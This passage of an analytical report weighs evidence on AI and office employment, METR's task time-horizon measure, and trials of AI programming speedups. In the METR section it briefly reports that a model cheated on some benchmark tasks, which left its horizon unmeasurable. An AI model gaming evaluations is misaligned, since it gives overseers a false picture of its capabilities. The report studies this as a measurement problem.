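The assistant probably handled the quicker chats. If every chat took the same time and two-thirds of them equalled the work of 700 people, another 350 people could have handled the rest. Yet in May 2025 Siemiatkowski spoke of "the few thousand human agents" whom Klarna still hired through contractors. The comparison is rough because some of those agents may have done other work, but it fits the pattern in the invoice office, where a minority of exceptions takes up most of the hours.

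Accounts differ on whether anyone lost a job. In a podcast interview reported by Customer Experience Dive, Siemiatkowski said Klarna had stopped using some contract workers, whose employers moved them to other clients. But the outlet's November report says Klarna laid people off. Siemiatkowski also said AI had allowed Klarna to shrink its own headcount from 7,000 to 3,000, and he expected it to be below 2,000 by 2030.

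### Block's layoffs

In February 2026 Block, the American payments company behind Square and Cash App, announced that it would lay off more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 employees. American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning* put the cut at about 40%. Jack Dorsey, the chief executive, told shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company". The share price rose by more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026). Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*).

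Block had other reasons to cut staff. Mason notes in *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes nearly half its staff in AI bet* that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its shares lagged. Parameter gives Block's headcount as 3,835 in 2019 and about 13,000 at its peak in 2023, so even after the layoffs Block employed about 50% more people than before the pandemic. Its chief financial officer denied that the company was correcting for overstaffing and told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to equip teams with better tools.

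Fortune also reported that Block's gross profit per employee was about $1 million in 2025 and would reach about $2 million in 2026 if the company met its targets. The staff cut alone would account for most of that increase. If Block had kept its gross profit the same and cut its staff from 10,000 to 6,000, gross profit per employee would have risen to about $1.7 million whether or not AI did any of the work.

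A better test is whether 6,000 people can keep doing the work that 10,000 did. In August 2026 Dorsey said that Block was developing and releasing products faster than before (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Half a year without an obvious collapse counts against the view that the layoffs were reckless. But a company can run for some time on systems that former employees built, and Dorsey is judging his own decision. The case is also weak evidence about clerks, because Block is a technology company and cut jobs across the whole business.

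### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records cover far more employers than any set of company stories. The most widely discussed study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, first appeared in August 2025 and now has data up to June 2026. For the update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, to follow the same firms every month from January 2021. Their sample had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by exposure to language models and compared employment since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

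The study found no sign of mass displacement. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers.

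Press reports on the first version put the gap at 13%, a figure from a different calculation that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the current measure, the gap was already 15% in July 2025 and grew by four points over the following year.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them lost their jobs. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an assistant.

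Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. They tested other explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in some other respect. The table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, among firms with records since 2018. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

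| What the comparison adjusts for | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8.0 | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference, but education explains about half. This may be because exposed occupations employ many graduates, and the market for young graduates weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. Or AI could be good at the kind of knowledge people learn from courses and textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. The data cannot separate the two explanations, but a similar gap appeared in jobs that do not require a degree, which is some evidence against the first and is more relevant to clerical work.

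The sample and the timing also weaken the evidence. The gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys, and employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) also acknowledge that their estimates, when adjusted for changes in hiring at each firm, have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They now publish the main results monthly on a dashboard that covers 4.6 million workers, according to Fortune (2026).

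### The Danish evidence

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, could check whether the firms that cut hiring in Denmark were the ones using AI, which a study of occupations can't show. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including office clerks, customer support specialists and software developers. They linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours up to December 2024.

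They used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in, say, earnings among people who adopted chatbots and subtracts the change among similar people who did not. If earnings rose by 5% in both groups, the estimated effect is zero. The estimates for both earnings and hours were very close to zero, and precise enough to rule out an average effect larger than 2% in either direction. They found no significant effect in any of the 11 occupations.

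Part of the reason is that chatbots saved little time. The first version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put the average saving at 3%, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Most users (85%) spent the saved time on other work tasks. Some took on new tasks, such as checking what the AI had written. Chatbot users were also more likely than non-users to change occupation, and office support was one of the two kinds of work they most often moved into.

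The 2026 version responds directly to the American study. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations had fallen in Denmark too, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not differ from others in employment or hiring, even for young workers. If chatbots were replacing junior staff, the decline should have been larger at those workplaces.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider such comparisons promising but limited. Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so adopters may differ from other firms in ways that hide an effect. A bank may also stop hiring trainees because it expects to adopt AI later, but it would be counted as unaffected because it hasn't adopted AI yet.

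The more serious limit is that the Danish records end in December 2024, when office workers were mostly using chatbots to draft and look things up, so the records provide no evidence about the agents of 2026. They do weaken the case that AI started the decline. The American gap had also reached 15% by July 2025, before agents could complete more than a small share of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. AI probably explains part of the gap, and more of its recent growth than of its beginning.

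### The American figures in late 2026

Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). About ten million more Americans would have to be out of work for it to reach even the lower end of Amodei's range. Amodei's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment and that he did not expect a noticeable one within a year. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found unemployment had not worsened for workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, compared with other workers. This is good evidence against mass layoffs, but it could easily miss a fall in hiring, because official statistics classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job and so do not assign an occupation to graduates who have never been hired.

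The latest detailed official figures on clerical employment are for 2025, when the United States had nearly 19 million office and administrative jobs.

AI use at work was common but mostly occasional. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53% of American employees said in the third quarter that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. About a quarter of businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

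The same article reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in an economy with some 170 million jobs. The pace has picked up. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted around 55,000 such cuts in all of 2025, according to Dagens' *Microsoft AI chief says white-collar jobs could be automated within 18 months*. Mint's *Microsoft AI Chief Mustafa Suleyman has a grim warning for every office worker* reports that the consultancy had already counted 49,135 in 2026 by about the middle of May.

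These counts rely on the reasons that companies give, and companies have motives to name AI. Investors would rather hear that a company is ahead of its competitors in AI than that it hired too many people, as the jump in Block's share price illustrates. Leggett suspected that Klarna's claims about savings were connected to its preparations to sell shares to the public. Some companies also lay people off because of what they expect AI to do, then find that they need them back. In a survey described in International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026), 52% of the American and British workers surveyed had encountered people returning to jobs they had lost to AI. This does not mean that companies reversed half of the layoffs, because one rehired worker may have dozens of colleagues.

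Layoff counts can also understate the effect of AI. When Klarna ended its use of contract workers, its own layoffs did not rise. Axios reported in 2025 that few managers wanted to admit publicly that they were asking whether AI could do a job before filling it. If employers respond to AI mainly by hiring less, as the ADP records suggest, most of the effect will not appear in these counts.

Amodei was right that young office workers would be affected first, but their employment is falling far too slowly to meet his forecast. To halve in five years, employment has to fall by about 13% a year. Among 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups, it fell by about 3% a year between November 2022 and June 2026. His forecast still has until 2030, and he expects the change to speed up. Suleyman's forecast has eight months left. If it is about adoption, it will almost certainly fail, since only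 one employee in six uses AI every day. If it is about capability, it is less clearly wrong, but the best systems would have to improve much faster on office software than they did during 2026.

### Why offices are slow to adopt AI

The first obstacle is that a capable model starts without access to the company's records. Klarna's assistant could not explain refusals at first, and doing so requires information about the customer's case as well as fluent writing. Someone has to connect the systems, decide what the AI may see and change, and rewrite procedures around it. Use also depends heavily on the employer. In the Danish survey, about 40% of workers had tried chatbots at work where the employer did nothing to promote them, compared with 93% where the employer encouraged their use and provided both a company chatbot and training. Only 28% of the second group used them every day.

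Trust in AI takes time to build because its mistakes are uneven. McCrory describes AI's abilities as "stubbornly jagged", meaning a model can do one task very well and fail at another that looks no harder. He reports that every occupation in the government's database includes tasks for which people don't use Claude, and that people who know a field well recover better when the model goes wrong. An office that dismisses its experienced clerks therefore loses the people best able to catch the errors.

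The company also remains responsible for what its software does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong information about discounted fares. In an accounts office, a similar mistake could send a payment to the wrong supplier, and the company may never get the money back. Many employers will want a person to approve payments long after AI makes fewer mistakes than clerks do.

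Once a company trusts the system, it can avoid layoffs, with their severance costs and bad publicity, by leaving vacancies unfilled. Suppose an office has 100 clerks and 15% of them leave each year. If it replaces none of them, it has 85 clerks after one year and 52 after four. The office has lost almost half its clerical jobs without laying anyone off, and the people hurt are mostly young applicants who never got an interview. But the speed depends on how fast clerks leave, so even an employer with a fully capable system in January 2027 might take until 2031 to halve its clerical staff this way.

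## METR's measure of how long a task AI can finish

Forecasters often use METR's time horizon to estimate what AI will be able to do next. The time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent can finish at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and the agent itself usually works several times faster.

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure is more relevant to when AI could build other AI systems than to when it could do clerical work. AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model use the measure to estimate dates.

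### From a set of tasks to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method in March 2025:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer could score, from about a second to 30 hours long. Recognising which of four files is a shell script, for example, takes a person three seconds. Converting data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.
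2. They timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average. A task's length, t, is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks they used estimates instead.
3. They ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and recorded every run as a success or a failure.
4. They fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to each agent's results. It gives the probability of success on a task of length t as P = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))). The fitting procedure chooses h and β to match the results.
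5. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The formula gives 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). METR puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.59. With that β, the predicted success rate is 81% on one-hour tasks and 22% on 100-hour tasks.

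A model with a 50% success rate can succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then estimated at a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

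### The trend

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) increased the number of tasks to 228 and the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was still 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The table gives METR's estimates for selected models.

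| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
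| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | about 16 hours | too long to measure reliably |

METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, then corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026. The figures for the older models predate that correction.

The 80% horizon rose from 37 seconds for GPT-4 to about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6 and about four hours for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was ten times its 80% horizon, and readers of the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* wondered why the ratio had grown. The ratio was back to about four for Mythos Preview, so the increase may have been noise.

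The pace of growth is more certain than any single horizon. If METR chose easy tasks, the horizons of all models would be too long, but the doubling time would hardly change. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those estimates could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could also change if METR used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which the study could not test.

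It is less clear how much progress has sped up. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models' horizons rose from two to 30 minutes between early 2023 and early 2025, which probably makes growth since 2023 look faster than it was.

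This problem doesn't affect growth after o3, which was all above 30 minutes. If o3's two-hour horizon had doubled every seven months, the best model of February 2026 would have had a horizon of 5.4 hours. Doubling every four months would have given 11.4 hours, close to METR's estimate of 12 for Opus 4.6. But the 95% range for that estimate includes both figures. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

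*METR Time Horizons* accepts that the acceleration is real but expects it to end. It puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and links the faster pace to reinforcement learning. Companies can increase their spending on this training very quickly only while it is a small part of their computing budgets, and the post expects it to become a large part in 2026 or 2027.

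### When the horizon would reach a month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees need about that long to learn enough about a company to be useful. Their central estimate for when AI would reach that horizon was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued.

The same calculation can be done with newer figures. A horizon of h hours must double log₂(167/h) times to reach 167 hours. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, that is log₂(13.9), or 3.8, doublings, which would take about 15 months at four months per doubling.

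| Starting horizon of Opus 4.6 | Doublings needed | At four months each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours (50% success) | 3.8 | May 2027 | spring 2028 |
| 5 hours (low end of the range) | 5.1 | October 2027 | January 2029 |
| 66 hours (high end of the range) | 1.3 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| 70 minutes (80% success) | 7.2 | mid-2028 | spring 2030 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by about a year at the fast pace and two years at the slow one. Even an 80% success rate would be poor for an employee. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the graph doesn't measure reliable performance, since METR has no figures for 95% or 99% success.

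All these dates also assume that the trend continues. Automated AI research could speed it up, and a shortage of computing power could slow it down.

### Why the measure is running out

METR can estimate a model's 50% horizon only if its test includes enough tasks that the model fails. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable. Analysts who follow METR's rules must therefore leave out some of the models most informative about the current pace of progress. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which extends the trend to tasks that take a person a working year, omits every model measured above 16 hours.

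Adding longer tasks takes a lot of human work. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In the 2025 paper, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the sets of longer tasks. If they succeeded equally often at month-long tasks, METR would need about six months of professional work to time three successful attempts at one task.

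In June 2026 METR could not give a reliable time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

The tasks are also tidier than real work, since they come with full instructions and a program scores the result. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived, and the human sample so small and biased, that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because the trend holds even if the human times are far off. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks for "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast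 as on the others.

Witkin has a stronger case on the scoring. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that maintainers, the people in charge of a software project, would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the project's automatic tests. Scores based on such tests can therefore be too high even for programming.

METR has since built harder tests, described in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at judgement than at coding. They fell short of people at scoring philosophical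 arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing tests is part of AI R&D, so this is direct evidence that a long horizon on software tasks does not yet mean a model can do research.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published in November 2026, is the most detailed criticism of the trend. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own researchers' use of AI. He estimated that the 80% horizon on this real work was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He calculated that horizons based on tests would be 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and argued that the gap was growing.

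Naam estimated the test horizons behind those multiples from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, using the rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80% horizon. His multiples imply test horizons of about nine and six hours, while the longest 80% horizon he takes from METR's chart is four hours. With a four-hour horizon, the gaps would be 15-fold and 27-fold. Four hours is probably too low, since OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October.

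The OpenAI figures come from two reports. The first, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), appeared in September. OpenAI grouped the tasks researchers gave coding agents by how long a person would probably need. It used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

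OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the figures in November. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports how often the agents succeeded without human intervention:

| Length of task for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

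Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing software to run finished models for users.

These results support Naam on the level of agents' ability. If agents succeed at 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, their 80% horizon on this work must be well under two hours. METR's curve gives rough horizons from the table if each group is treated as a single task length in the middle of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours). For October, the 50% horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes, the same as Naam's figure.

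His claim about growth is only half right. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon was on course to double only about every 19 months. These figures are very rough because each curve has just two points, especially at 80%, which is far outside the range of the data. Google's chart covers a single period, so it provides no evidence about growth.

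OpenAI warned that part of the improvement could also come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The success rate rises if researchers learn what the agents are good at and give them more suitable tasks, and falls if they trust the agents with harder problems.

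Familiarity with the code explains much of the gap in level. METR times people who are new to a project, while an experienced employee already knows the code. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, who took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. At that ratio, a job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might take a contractor between 80 minutes and almost five hours. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who knows the project, adjusting for this difference would reduce Naam's 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. Messier tasks and stricter standards could account for the rest.

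The date depends more on the rate of growth than on the level. Going from 16 minutes to 167 hours takes 9.3 doublings. Starting from October 2026, they would end in late 2029 at four months per doubling, early 2032 at seven months, and about 2041 at 19 months. Naam's critique is a good reason to add a few years to any date read directly from METR's graph. It would justify adding a decade only if growth at 80% success is as slow as the OpenAI figures suggest, and seven months of data cannot establish that.

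### Whether the trend applies to clerical work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a simplified version of the method to other kinds of work. Horizons grew exponentially in most of them, but from very different levels. Much clerical work requires operating a computer by looking at the screen, and horizons for that were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. If that ratio still held in February 2026, a 12-hour software horizon would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes of such work. Reaching 12 hours would then take about two years if the horizon doubled every four months, or three to four years if it doubled every seven. Agents have become much better with desktop programs since the 2025 study, so the gap may have narrowed.

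In most clerical jobs, though, the main obstacle is reliability rather than task length. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because the problems don't depend on each other. By the same rule, a day spent matching 400 invoices is a one-minute task done 400 times. The best agents already have horizons longer than a minute at 50% success, but an accounts office needs a success rate closer to 99%.

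METR does not report 99% horizons, since measuring them would take many more tasks, including very short ones. Estimates from the existing data vary widely. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a person. Its success rate is then 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. For Opus 4.6, with h at 12 hours, this gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's logistic curve gives about 19 seconds. Only Ord's estimate implies that the model can process a one-minute invoice with 99% reliability.

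Bookkeeping is more like METR's long tasks, because its mistakes carry into later entries. But a bookkeeping clerk also relies on knowledge that METR deliberately keeps out of its tasks, such as which supplier always bills twice and which manager has to approve a refund. METR's trend is a good reason to expect AI to improve quickly at clerical work, but predicting when AI could take over that work would require a similar trend for office tasks at 99% success.

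## Trials of whether AI tools speed up programmers

An agent that fails half the time can still save a programmer time, if the programmer can quickly tell which attempts are good. Researchers use the word uplift for how many times as much work a person gets done with AI as without it in the same time. An uplift below 1 means that AI slows the person down. The uplift of AI companies' own staff directly affects the second forecast, because it shows how much AI is already speeding up AI R&D while people still do part of the work.

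### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and help improve, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and a typical project had over a million lines of code.

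Each developer listed jobs that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that job. One job was to fix a program that split text into sentences but counted each exclamation mark in "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" as a separate sentence. The developer expected the repair to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The developer was assigned to work without AI, and the job took 24 minutes.

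The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for, and most recorded their screens. Because they chose the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not improve the result just by producing more code or splitting one job into several.

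| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 1.64 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

AI slowed the developers by an estimated 19%, and they did not notice. The 95% range runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is very uncertain. Tasks with AI took 34% longer on average before adjustment, but they happened by chance to be slightly harder, and the 19% estimate corrects for that.

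The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take a long time. They were wrong specifically about AI, and remained wrong after many hours of using it. A change in the kind of work cannot explain the mistake, because they worked on the same tasks they had listed in advance.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' excessive optimism about AI. Developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks that allowed it, so those who judged its value correctly could have avoided most of the slowdown by working as usual.

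Two other causes were how well the developers knew their projects and how large those projects were. Domenic Denicola, for example, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. An expert on such a project often knows at once which lines to change, while the AI has to search for them. The AI also had no access to unwritten knowledge, such as why the developers avoid a certain shortcut. Its work was also unreliable, and the developers accepted less than 44% of what it generated and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

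Neither inexperience with Cursor nor a change of editor explains the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but they were slowed down about as much as the others. Developers who used a similar editor with and without AI also took longer with AI. It is less clear whether some developers accepted slower work because it was less tiring.

The trial is limited evidence about other programmers because its participants were sixteen experts working on mature projects, which is close to the worst case for an AI assistant. Becker and colleagues thought large gains were possible on new projects or unfamiliar code. Exame's *IA aumentou em 26% as tarefas concluídas por desenvolvedores, diz estudo* (2026) describes a study that pooled trials at three companies with 4,867 developers. Those who got an AI tool for completing lines of code finished 26% more tasks, equivalent to about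 21% less time per task if the tasks stayed the same size. Less experienced developers gained more. The two studies' results are compatible, though counting finished tasks is a weaker measure because developers may divide their work differently when they have AI.

The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, so the 19% figure has little bearing on when AI will automate programming. The gap between how fast programmers felt they worked and their measured speed remains more relevant, because most later evidence comes from people's own estimates.

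### The follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February, METR (2026) reported results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group's speed.

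METR concluded that the figures were unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

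A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts five of them to 1.8 hours each and the other five to 0.4 hours each, so the whole list takes 11 hours instead of 20, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of 10%.

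Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. If three agents work side by side and each finishes a task in an hour, the developer gets three tasks done in that hour. But recording one hour for each task would show no gain over doing each by hand in an hour.

METR (2026) tried to avoid these problems by studying 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same results. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, and the employee with the highest figure also ran the most agents at once. METR treats these numbers as a rough upper limit on the productivity gain, because people use an agent when they expect it to help and for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Without AI, an employee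 would have skipped about half of the code changes in a sample of eight.

People's own estimates of the gain from AI have risen too. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Asked about March 2025, they estimated a median gain of 1.3 times. At about that time, the developers in the first trial believed AI made them 1.25 times as fast, but they actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without it. METR's own employees, who knew about that error, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey.

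That is a good reason to discount the survey, but nobody knows by how much. The developers' refusal to work without AI suggests the tools had become more useful, although people might also refuse because working without AI is unpleasant.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Merging code means adding it to the version the company uses. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic cautioned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

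A researcher might code for four hours a day and spend another four on other work, such as choosing experiments and discussing results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the same work takes four and a half hours, with half an hour for coding and four hours for the rest. Total output rises by a factor of 8/4.5, or about 1.8. More generally, if coding takes a share s of the time and becomes g times as fast, output is multiplied by 1/((1 − s) + s/g). When s is one half, even instant coding could not more than double output. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

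This calculation assumes that the researcher keeps the old mix of work, so the amount of code also rises only 1.8 times. An eightfold rise in code means that people do more coding relative to other work. METR (2026) showed that the answer then depends on which day's work one measures. The table applies its method to the same researcher, who still spends four hours on each kind of work.

| Question | Calculation | Uplift |
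|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old day's work with AI? | 8 ÷ (0.5 + 4) | 1.8 |
| How much more valuable is the new day's work? | √8, by one common formula | 2.8 |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | (32 + 4) ÷ 8 | 4.5 |

When people are asked how much AI speeds them up, they tend to estimate how much longer the same work would have taken without it. This gives a higher figure than other measures of speedup because it counts every chart and dashboard, including those not worth making by hand. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it easy "Cadillac tasks".

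The formula in the middle row comes from Thomas Kwa, who led METR's first paper on time horizons. He used it in July 2026 to argue that AI had probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. It is a Cobb–Douglas function, standard in economics, in which output is (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β), and β is the share of time that people spent coding before AI. If code rises eightfold, other work stays the same, and β is one half, output is multiplied by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

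Cobb–Douglas assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried treating code as a worse or a better substitute, and the estimated uplift barely changed. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time to other work, so coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times the code. This frees enough hours that the uplift is still 2.75. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a roughly fivefold speed-up explains the eightfold rise, and the uplift is 2.91. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, he got an uplift between 2.3 and 2.7.

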